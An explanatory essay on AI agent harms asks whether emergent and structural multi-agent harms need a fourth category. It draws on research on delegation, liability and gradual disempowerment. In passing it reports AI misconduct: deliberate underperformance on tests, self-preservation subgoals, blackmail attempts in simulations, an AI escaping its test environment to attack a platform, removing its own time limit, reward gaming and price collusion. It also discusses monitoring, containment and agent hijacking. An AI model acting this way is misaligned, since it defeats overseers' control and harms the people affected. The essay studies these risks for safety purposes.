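# Do harms that emerge from many interacting AI agents need a category of their own?

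## The three categories of AI agent harm and the tools matched to them

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks for a better mobile phone contract. The agent gets a list of offers from a price-comparison site, picks one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee. A chatbot would have described these steps for the person to take.

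An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and delegation is handing work over to the agent. Both terms are older than AI. In economics and law, an agent is anyone who acts for someone else, so a company's managers are the agents of its shareholders. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish delegation from merely splitting up a task because delegating also hands over authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the result.

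In what economists call the principal-agent problem, an agent may have their own motives, withhold information and act against the principal's wishes. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that most current AI agents have such a hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests. An AI system can also defeat its principal's purpose without any agenda of its own, by exploiting a loophole in its objective.

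Writers on AI agents commonly sort the harm agents do into three categories: malicious use, faulty delegation and self-originated goals. The fault lies in a person's intent in the first, in the handover of the task in the second, and in the agent's own aims in the third. Researchers disagree about whether these categories leave out harms that arise among many agents, each harmless alone, and from the incentives around them.

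### Where the fault lies

Malicious use is harm that a person intends and uses an agent to cause. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, mention a romance-scam agent that does exactly what its principal wants. It talks to hundreds of victims at once, and each victim sees only the persona in their own conversation.

In faulty delegation, the principal means well, but harm results from poor instructions, excessive permissions, weak supervision or the agent's error in carrying out the task. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant does so without recognizing that only the in-house team should see it, causing a privacy breach.

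The third category covers harm from an agent pursuing self-originated goals, which are aims that no principal gave it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even an innocuous task can lead a capable agent to subgoals such as self-preservation, since an agent can do most tasks better if it stays switched on. There is already some evidence of unwanted aims. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites simulations, built to put an AI system's goals in conflict, in which leading models sometimes attempted blackmail. Chocron and colleagues also place in this category the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and attacked the platform.

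These three categories don't seem to originate in a single paper, and they recur in slightly different forms. The closest published match is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) list misuse, mistakes and misalignment. They add structural risks as a fourth area and say that the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Chocron and colleagues describe a spectrum from misconfigured agents, through agents whose objectives have drifted from their operators', to deliberate abuse, but for their own purposes they divide it in two by whether the operator intended harm.

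Other reports classify these harms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also has three categories, but it combines unreliable systems and loss of control under "malfunctions" and uses another category for "systemic risks" such as disruption of the labour market. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from a group of national cyber agencies, sorts harms by the part of the system that is exposed, under the headings privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

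Faulty delegation can be hard to distinguish from self-originated goals. Gabriel and colleagues describe an agent trained on a boat-racing game that repeatedly crashed into point-scoring objects instead of finishing the race. It was pursuing the high score its designers had set as its goal, so the fault lies in the delegation. They also describe an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. Nobody had asked for that, but the system was in some sense still working on its assignment, so the case could fit either category. Shah and colleagues base the distinction on what the system knows. In their account, an AI system that causes harm without realising it has made a mistake, while one that knowingly goes against its developer's intent is misaligned. They concede that this requires a very expansive notion of what it means for a system to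 know something.

They group harms this way because the same kind of measure tends to work against harms with the same kind of fault. Defending against a hostile person differs from defending against a hostile system, and when neither is hostile, ordinary safety engineering such as testing prevents much of the harm.

### Where society can step in

Measures against harm also differ in when they act. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to the damage it does into five steps: development, diffusion (the capability becomes available to users), use, initial harm and impact. Measures that act before development or diffusion change what AI systems can do or who can get hold of them. The remaining measures are societal adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from a capability without changing which capabilities exist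 or how far they have spread.

Their worked example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people to get into a company's systems. The table follows this example step by step, except in the two rows on controlling the capability itself, which use their general examples.

| Step | What happens | What could reduce the harm just before this step |
|---|---|---|
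| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages | The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gains access to the model | The company offers the model only through an interface it controls, and cuts off customers who break its terms |
| Use | The criminal automates the writing of spear-phishing messages | **Avoidance:** firms make staff names and contact details harder to find; the state makes punishment a credible threat |
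| Initial harm | Someone falls for a message, and the criminal reaches sensitive information | **Defence:** firms train staff, flag suspect emails, and let very few people open sensitive files, and then only with colleagues' approval |
| Impact | The criminal sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a state, which copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses | **Remedy:** the manufacturer has planted false documents among the real ones; governments discourage staff with relevant know-how from working for that state |

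Bernardi and colleagues count penalties as avoidance, even though courts sentence criminals after the damage, because the threat of punishment deters people before they act. They also define "use" broadly, to include use that carries a worrying chance of unintended harm, and note that when people lose control of an AI system there may be no user, only a system in operation. So the chain can accommodate faulty delegation and goals the system forms itself, as well as plainly malicious use such as the phishing case.

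The case for adaptation rests on falling costs. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a given capability, it gets harder to control who has it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the same authors, uses cars as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles was still growing, helped by seatbelts, enforced speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. It is unknown whether adaptation will work as well for AI. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim for the merits of the measures they list, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such measures work against AI harms.

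### Tools for each category

The typical tools against malicious use are punishment and identity checks. Punishment depends on identity checks because it deters only people who expect the authorities to find them, and a criminal who works through an agent has little reason to expect this. The victim sees the messages but not the account behind them, while the company that hosts the model has the account in its logs but doesn't know which session did the harm. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses agent identifiers, which would let a bank or website recognize that it is dealing with an agent, and which one.

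Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent after the event. An authority plants a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, in material the agent is about to read. The company hosting the model then searches its logs for that string within a narrow window of time to find the account. A careful criminal can filter out odd strings, so the authority can instead plant content that the agent needs for its task, which the criminal can't remove without spoiling the scam. The method doesn't cover agents whose operators host the model themselves.

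Threats do much less to prevent harm that nobody intended. For these harms, the tools limit what is delegated to the agent, through scoped permissions and confirmation steps. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who authorises her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires automatically, Alice can revoke it earlier, and a digital record names her as the accountable owner. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry, MDDI, advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access to tools, and to require human approval at set checkpoints.

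Where to put the checkpoints is a matter of judgement. Tomašev and colleagues would put stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or a sent email, than on a draft. Gabriel and colleagues caution that an assistant that keeps asking for approval is hardly worth having. When a delegation goes wrong, several parties could often have stopped it. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* includes the case of an agent that makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The company deploying the agent could have required approval, the user could have kept the power to buy, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. OpenAI worries that each can then blame the others. Courts can settle the matter afterwards, which is remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' sense. In February 2024, for example, a tribunal held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had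 mistakenly offered a customer.

An agent with aims of its own may cause harm even if its principal gave it careful instructions and narrow permissions. *How to Count AIs* argues that holding only principals accountable cannot be enough once agents act on such aims. The typical tools are containment and monitoring. Shah and colleagues would first train the model not to acquire bad aims, then plan for that to fail by treating the system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the training is part of development, limiting the agent's access to resources is avoidance, and a monitor that halts an action midway is defence. Chan and colleagues add that an agent may have started other agents, that people have no reliable way to tell when it has, and that switching off the original may leave the others running.

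### Emergent harm and structural harm

All these tools work on one principal, one agent or one handover. Shah and colleagues' fourth area, structural risks, covers harms that arise from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The second condition amounts to a single-actor test. The definition requires both conditions, but a harm can meet one without the other.

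Emergent harm is harm produced by the interaction of several agents, none of which would cause it alone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises the possibility of agents overwhelming public submission systems. If ten thousand residents each had an agent send the town planning office one accurate comment on a new road in the same afternoon, the staff could not keep up, even though each comment would be easy to handle alone and no agent had done anything unusual. The agents would not need to communicate to interact, because they would be competing for the same staff time.

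Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with requests. This looks the same to the company receiving the requests, but it is faulty delegation because the operator can stop the flood by repairing one agent. Emergent harm can also build up through feedback, as when trading programs react to one another's trades. Chan and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. Testing each agent before release is a poor guide to such effects. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warn that new threats can appear in a network of agents after deployment even when people understand each agent's capabilities well.

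Structural harm comes from the incentives and conditions around the actors, so changing one actor barely changes the risk. Bernardi and colleagues describe a case, without using the term, in their scenario of growing reliance on AI decision-makers. AI systems start to look cheaper or better than human managers and officials, so one institution after another relies on them on cost-benefit grounds. The systems' work becomes too complex for people to check, so institutions bring in AI auditors as well. Eventually AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight, though no individual intended harm. A firm that keeps humans in charge may lose ground to its rivals while making society barely safer. This scenario does not require the AI systems to interact with one another.

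"Emergent" describes how a harm comes about and "structural" describes what drives it, so one harm can be both. For example, when sellers' pricing programs react to one another and prices stay high, the harm is emergent because it comes from the programs' interaction, and structural because profit gives no seller a reason to stop.

### Two ways to leave a harm out

Sorting harms into categories can leave out a harm that fits none of them, and the planning office case may be an example. The residents meant well, their instructions were clear, each agent had permission to make only one comment, and the agents pursued no aims of their own. Calling this faulty delegation would mean saying that each resident supervised badly by failing to foresee what the neighbours' agents would do.

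A classification can also miss a harm when one of its categories fits but that category's tools don't address the harm. Reliance on AI decision-makers may be an example. It is fair to say that each institution handed over too much authority with too little supervision, which is faulty delegation by definition. But scoped permissions and confirmation steps work only within an institution that chooses to adopt them, while the pressure that causes the trouble comes from outside and makes them hard to keep.

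The two omissions need different fixes. If no category fits a harm, the classification needs a new category or a wider definition of an existing one. If the tools fall short, adding a category won't supply better ones, and somebody has to find measures that act on more than one principal at a time. Even if every harm fits one of the three categories, it remains an open question whether the tools for that category can prevent it.

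## The case for a fourth category

The argument that the usual categories leave something out is older than today's AI agents. In the late 2010s, writers commonly divided AI risk into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then focuses on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals.

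The same objection applies to the three categories of agent harm. Malicious use is just misuse, and faulty delegation and self-originated goals are mostly ways for a system to do something nobody intended. Someone who sorts harms this way still looks for one bad actor, one careless delegation or one system pursuing its own goals.

### Changing one actor

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as an illustration. Mobilising an army by rail meant following interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and couldn't mobilise only part of the army. On one prominent reading, this helped to turn a series of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but on this reading they contributed to the war while working as designed and without anyone misusing them.

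The argument depends on what would happen if one party behaved differently. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Both expect the change to make harm less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that in many situations the risk would stay about the same, because the surrounding conditions would still push towards harm. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The single-actor test applies the same counterfactual to a particular harm, checking whether a change in one person's or one system's behaviour would have prevented it.

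The test can have a different result for a single harm than for the underlying risk. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the system off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. A few people could probably have prevented this crash by leaving the system on, but the commercial pressure would have remained and could have led to another dangerous shortcut.

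Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim is about the continuing risk. They present structure as a perspective to add to misuse and accident. They also apply it to cases that look like plain accidents, such as the Uber crash, so some of their argument also supports the view that structure is a feature of every harm.

The case for a fourth category is stronger where AI changes the situation without any AI system misbehaving. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a rival track a state's previously secure missiles and submarines, that state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would then have raised the risk of war, even if it played no part in the fighting, and there would be no agent to contain or delegation to correct.

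### Google DeepMind's four areas

Dafoe was also among the Google DeepMind researchers, with Shah and colleagues, who listed structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Their definition of structural risks uses the same counterfactual, but applies it to an AI system's alignment and safety controls as well as to people.

The paper names a main driver for each area. For structural risks it is "incentives, culture, etc.", while for the other three it is a hostile user, a hostile system and the complexity of the world.

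The other three areas roughly match the three-way sort, though the boundaries fall in different places:

- **Misuse** is close to malicious use, except that Shah and colleagues also require the harm to go against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment** is wider than self-originated goals. It includes a chatbot that flatters its users because human raters rewarded agreement during training, which is hardly an aim of the chatbot's own.
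- **Mistakes** cover part of faulty delegation. In their example, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. But Shah and colleagues sort by what the system knew, so a principal's poor instructions or weak supervision have no area of their own.

Structural risks have no counterpart in the three-way sort. Their boundary is also unsettled, because Shah and colleagues later define them differently in the same paper, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over such a long period that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. A market crash that trading programs cause within minutes could meet the first definition but not the second. One of the paper's own examples, AI companions that distract people from human relationships, could meet the second but not the first, because the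 harm builds up slowly and a person could often avoid it by changing their own habits. For harms that arise quickly among many agents, only the first definition supports a separate category.

### Ten agents and one booking server

A small calculation shows how a harm can persist even if any one actor changes its behavior. Suppose ten users each have an agent looking for appointments on the same booking server. Each agent can send an extra request to check for cancellations. The request is worth 1 to the agent's own user because it improves the chance of a good slot. It also slows the server, a loss of 0.2 to each of the ten users, including the agent's own.

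If *k* agents send the request, each principal whose agent sends it ends up with 1 − 0.2*k*, and each principal whose agent abstains ends up with −0.2*k*.

| Agents sending | Each principal whose agent sends | Each principal whose agent abstains | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | – | −10 |
| 9 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −9 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| 4 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −4 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Sending a request leaves an agent's principal 0.8 better off than abstaining, whatever the other nine agents do, because the principal gains 1 and loses only 0.2. But each request takes a total of 2 from the group. So all ten agents send, and every principal ends at −1 instead of the 0 they would have had if all abstained. If only one agent abstains, its principal drops to −1.8, and the group's net loss falls only from 10 to 9.

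Users can do better by abstaining together, but only if at least six of them do. Five who abstain end at −1, the same as when everyone sends. Six end at −0.8, while the four who keep sending end at +0.2. Each of the six could still gain 0.8 by breaking the agreement, so it would probably need some enforcement. The same problem arises whenever the harm an action does to each person is smaller than the private gain but the total harm is larger. Here the harm is 0.2 per person and 2 in total, and the private gain is 1.

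Like the flood of comments at the planning office, this harm is hard to place in any of the three categories. The agents aren't making errors, since each does what serves its principal best. One could call the instructions poor, but a principal who improved theirs while the others didn't would be worse off.

One party, the server's operator, could prevent the loss alone by limiting how many requests each user may send. Read literally, Shah and colleagues' definition would then exclude the case, because one system's safety controls would have been enough. A defender of the fourth category can reply that the limit works only because it binds all ten users at once. That seems right to me as an account of why the limit works, but it means that the single-actor test must apply to the parties whose actions add up to the harm, not to anyone who can set rules for all of them.

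### When every agent serves its principal

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what a category for interacting agents would include. It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by training one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Base models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31. The experiment was small and the models are now old, but it shows that harm can occur when neither agent is at fault, since each followed the correct rules for its own country. It also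 shows that a single actor can fix an emergent harm, because retraining either model on the other's convention would have removed the clash.

Conflict, in their sense, covers any outcome among agents with different but overlapping goals in which someone could be better off without anyone being worse off. The booking server case qualifies because all ten users would prefer 0 to −1. Hammond and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest.

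Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers' pricing programs keeping prices high at customers' expense.

Their main argument against relying on alignment is that an aligned agent does what its principal wants, so when principals have conflicting interests, their agents will pursue conflicting interests too. On the booking server, better alignment doesn't help, because an agent that serves its principal more faithfully is more certain to send the extra request.

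Greater capability may not help either. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents will achieve more effectively. But they note that AI systems could also help settle conflicts by searching a wider range of possible deals, monitoring agreements or mediating.

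They also discuss an unusual solution for very similar agents. If all ten booking agents run on the same model, each might reason that the others will choose as it does. Then effectively either all of them send the request or none do, and it is better if none do. Some decision theorists endorse this kind of reasoning. But it doesn't protect the agents from a different agent that sends the request anyway, and that agent's principal would profit.

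Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The last column below applies each one to the booking agents.

| Risk factor | What it means | How it might appear on the booking server |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | An agent hides that its principal could take a later slot, so two users miss a swap that would suit both |
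| Network effects | Small changes in a few agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group | One agent wrongly reports that bookings are about to close, others pass it on, and there is a rush |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour undesirable behaviour | Users keep the agents that get the best slots, which are the ones that send the most requests |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | The server slows down, agents retry sooner, and the server slows down further |
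| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | Everyone would gain from a limit, but no one trusts the others to keep to it |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has alone | Agents that hold a few slots each come to control the whole calendar |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers | An attacker takes over one agent and uses it to send malicious instructions to the rest |

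They don't claim that the factors are exhaustive or separate. When they wrote, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare outside tightly controlled settings, which is why much of their evidence comes from simpler trading and pricing programs and from laboratory experiments.

### Safe agents in an unsafe collection

Interacting agents can cause harm even when their principals' interests don't conflict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, covers only cases where one organisation controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues write that even in these cases, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents."

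One of their examples is a retailer with two agents. The inventory agent's target is to have products available when customers order, and the cash-flow agent's target is to keep as little money as possible tied up in unsold stock. The inventory agent sees a product sell out occasionally and orders three months of reserve stock. The cash-flow agent responds by delaying purchase orders, so the inventory agent marks every order as critical. The cash-flow agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and swings between empty shelves and excess stock, while both agents meet their targets.

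In another example, the agents are not competing. One agent predicts a surge in demand for retro games consoles. A purchasing agent places huge orders, assuming that prices will stay the same, while a pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive.

Reid and colleagues identify six ways for such systems to fail:

- An error passes from agent to agent and grows.
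- Agents misunderstand one another's messages.
- Agents built on the same model share the same blind spots.
- Agents conform to a mistaken majority.
- Agents misjudge what other agents know or intend.
- Agents pursue targets that conflict.

Shared blind spots can cause a correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at the same time. For example, a bank might use five fraud-detection agents that are all versions of one model. If that model misreads a new kind of fraud, all five miss it, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe. This can happen even if the agents don't influence one another.

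These cases are invented illustrations, and some support the fourth category better than others. In one, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents then buy materials, reschedule the factory and book lorries for the larger number. Fixing the forecasting agent would have prevented that harm. In the retailer's order war, neither agent is faulty, but the retailer owns both and could end the war by giving them a common target. These examples support the claim that checking agents one at a time isn't enough, but they don't show that the harm is beyond any one organisation's control.

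*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* generalises the point by arguing that alignment doesn't compose. If a group of aligned agents has to be checked separately for alignment, then assurance about the individual agents doesn't carry over to the group. The same problem arises when the group interacts with institutions and other people. The paper cites several 2026 experiments in which groups did worse than their members, but concedes that none established that the members were perfectly aligned.

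Some people who test AI agents already treat the risks of interaction between agents as a separate category. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety benchmarks using ten risk categories. One is multi-agent risk, which in their view includes hazards that tests of single agents can't predict.

### Handing over decisions gradually

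The booking server could jam within seconds, but other harms that seem to need a fourth category could take decades. The main example is the gradual transfer of decisions to AI, as in Bernardi and colleagues' scenario of growing reliance on AI decision-makers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a process like this could permanently deprive humanity of control over its future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to run them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people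 producing things for other people.

If AI systems can do the work and make the decisions, this dependence weakens. Workers would earn a smaller share of income and so have less influence as consumers. A state that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. People could lose influence while remaining fairly rich, if growth or redistribution made up for lost wages. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to meet basic needs.

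Competition drives the handover. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to companies that don't. They also expect the pressures to spread from one part of society to another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. That makes the process hard to stop even if people notice it. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the handover, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

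OpenAI described a smaller version of this dynamic in 2023, when it distinguished the "indirect impacts" of many agents from the harm done by individual ones. A software company that thinks a competitor is using coding agents without supervision may feel forced to do the same, though the code occasionally contains serious security flaws. Every company's software ends up vulnerable, even if each would have preferred to move more slowly. Unlike the user who abstains on the booking server, a company that holds out gets some protection, because its own code is safer. But it may lose customers, and the rest of the industry's code is no safer.

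*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. It infers that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's economic needs are met.

The argument about gradual handover forecasts an outcome from incentives, and that outcome is far more speculative than the incentives themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside gradual disempowerment. A long pause in that progress would give institutions time to respond. But the case for a fourth category needs only the more modest claim that competition can push many institutions to rely on AI to a degree that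 none of them could reverse alone.

### The objection that the category is a bin

The best support for an objection comes from Shah and colleagues' own remarks. They call structural risks "a much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own approach. Their examples include AI companions, misinformation, growing inequality, shifts in the balance of military power and the possibility that AI systems are conscious. But they created their categories to group harms that similar measures can prevent. A category whose members have no measures in common seems to be defined only by what the other three don't cover.

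I think this objection works against a purely negative definition, such as "harm that no human or AI intends", but less well against one with a positive condition for membership. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, which removes AI companions from the category and keeps the booking server in. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) similarly counts behaviour as emergent only if it can't be deduced or explained from the behaviour of the single components.

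These conditions exclude some of the harms that supporters want the category to cover. A single AI system, sold to every government and company, could bring about the gradual handover of decisions. The nuclear example doesn't depend on interacting AI agents either. So a category based on interaction would cover emergent harm but leave out much structural harm.

The single-actor test does better here because it covers the booking server, the adoption race and the handover of decisions. It also suggests that the remedy for each has to change the behaviour of several actors together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that when a situation encourages risky action, coordinated change is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only effective one. Regulation and legal liability can bring about such change within a country. It is harder to achieve between countries because no authority stands above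 them, though the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a precedent.

The details would differ from case to case, as they do in the other categories. Tracing a scammer's account and preventing the theft of a model are very different tasks, but both are measures against malicious use. The drawback of the single-actor test is that it excludes some emergent harms, including the two driving models and the retailer's order war, where one party could have solved the problem.

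A fourth category also raises a practical worry that a better definition wouldn't remove. Shah and colleagues name structural risks but leave them out of their plan because, they say, these risks are much harder for an AI developer to address and often require new norms or institutions. That is a reasonable division of labour if somebody else takes up the work, but if nobody does, a fourth category could make the problem look more under control than it is.

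## The case for counting these harms as faulty delegation

Someone could accept everything in the planning office example and still deny that it calls for a new category. Ten thousand residents each sent an agent to comment on the new road, and each chose their agent's goal, permissions and limits. Their instructions would have been fine for an agent acting alone, but the residents could have guessed that their neighbours had agents too, and none planned for that. Driving at a speed that is safe on an empty motorway is careless in heavy traffic. On this view, the residents made the same kind of mistake when they delegated to their agents.

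The view also has a practical purpose. If a harm is put in a category for harms with no single author, every principal who contributed can say that nobody was responsible. Calling it faulty delegation keeps attention on what each principal should have done.

Few writers argue outright that every harm among many agents is a fault in somebody's delegation. The arguments for this view come from lawyers, economists and computer scientists who trace an agent's conduct back to the people behind it.

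### Someone launched every agent

Many legal rules make liability depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could therefore escape liability by using software, which has no intentions in the human sense. They would judge an agent's conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and hold people responsible for meeting it. They write that human beings are "always the real parties in interest" and that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

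Ayres and Balkin describe several ways to hold those people responsible. A principal answers for what an agent does on their behalf, much as an employer answers for an employee. A principal can also be liable for training or supervising an agent carelessly, and a company that hosts an AI program for others can be liable if the program creates foreseeable risks. They argue that regulation should even cover the choice to use AI at all. That would seem to include the choice to release an agent into a crowd of other agents, but they don't discuss crowds. Their worked examples are defamation and copyright infringement.

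Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can attribute an agent's conduct to people, and that doing so meets the practical needs that lead others to propose making AI systems legal persons.

The premise that somebody stands behind every agent can be challenged. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has dealt with non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two millennia, but always through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that position. This makes the responsible person harder to find, but it doesn't show that there wasn't one, since somebody launched the agent or launched another agent that launched it. Anyone who counts these harms as faulty delegation then has to explain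 how responsibility for the last agent's conduct gets back to the person at the start.

### How responsibility passes along a chain

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, which customers to target and whether the agent may hire help. Under American agency law, a human agent may appoint a subagent if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

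Tomašev and colleagues work out a similar arrangement for AI agents. Suppose a small firm tells its assistant, agent A, to arrange a stand at a trade fair. A hands the travel to agent B, which another company runs, and B hands the hotel booking to agent C, which belongs to a third company. Their scheme would then work like this:

1. Authority narrows at every handover. A can read the firm's calendar and spend £5,000. It gives B only the travel dates and £2,000, and B gives C only the hotel dates and £800. A criminal who takes over C gets no further than C's share.
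2. Each agent checks the one it hired. A has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its suppliers. So B checks C's booking and sends A a signed report. A checks B's own work, and also checks that B verified C's.
3. Claims pass back along the contracts. If C books a hotel in the wrong city, A's side claims against B, and B's side claims against C's. B can't escape by blaming its subcontractor.
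4. The chain has stopping points. Nobody can expect the firm's owner to audit the tenth agent down the line. At what Tomašev and colleagues call a liability firebreak, an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

The stopping points also address a weakness of today's agents, which tend to carry out any request that doesn't trigger their safety filters. A small misunderstanding at the start of a long delegation chain can therefore pass from agent to agent to the end. A person or company must ultimately be liable for the harm because, as Kolt notes, AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so a penalty would not deter them.

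This scheme assigns an owner to any failure within a chain, which is much of what supporters of the faulty-delegation view need. But it covers only agents that hired one another. The planning office received comments from ten thousand separate agents with no contracts between them, so its staff would have been overwhelmed even if every resident had followed the scheme perfectly.

Tomašev and colleagues list collusion and dependence on a small number of AI models as threats to the whole ecosystem, separately from malicious agents and malicious delegators. They also suggest measures for the market as a whole, such as a waiting period before anyone can bid again for a task that agents keep passing back and forth, or higher fees for frequent handovers.

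### Costs that fall on outsiders

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines an externality, a concept from economics, as an uncompensated cost that an activity imposes on third parties and that the people who cause it don't fully bear.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to an agent that orders supplies. The agent misreads a vendor's page and places forty orders before anyone checks, whereas a clerk who misread the same page would place one. The orders affect the vendor, a rival supplier and possibly workers whose safety depends on the part, none of whom had any say in the delegation. The expected harm to each is the product of the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and how far the error spreads before someone stops it. The total expected harm is the sum over everyone affected.

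The planning office case fits this account without any theory of emergence. If each comment takes ten minutes to process, ten thousand comments take about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten months of one person's work, and the residents do almost none of that work. Smoke from thousands of chimneys is a similar problem, because each household pays for its coal but not for the harm its smoke does to its neighbours.

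Economists usually recommend liability after the harm, regulation before it, or a corrective tax equal to the harm each person causes others. On the booking server, each extra request causes the other nine users a combined loss of 1.8, so a tax of 1.8 would turn the sender's gain of 0.8 into a loss of 1.

The externality argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody was responsible, because it traces all of the harm to choices that principals made. But it is weaker as evidence that those choices were faulty, just as a tax on coal doesn't imply that anyone burned it improperly.

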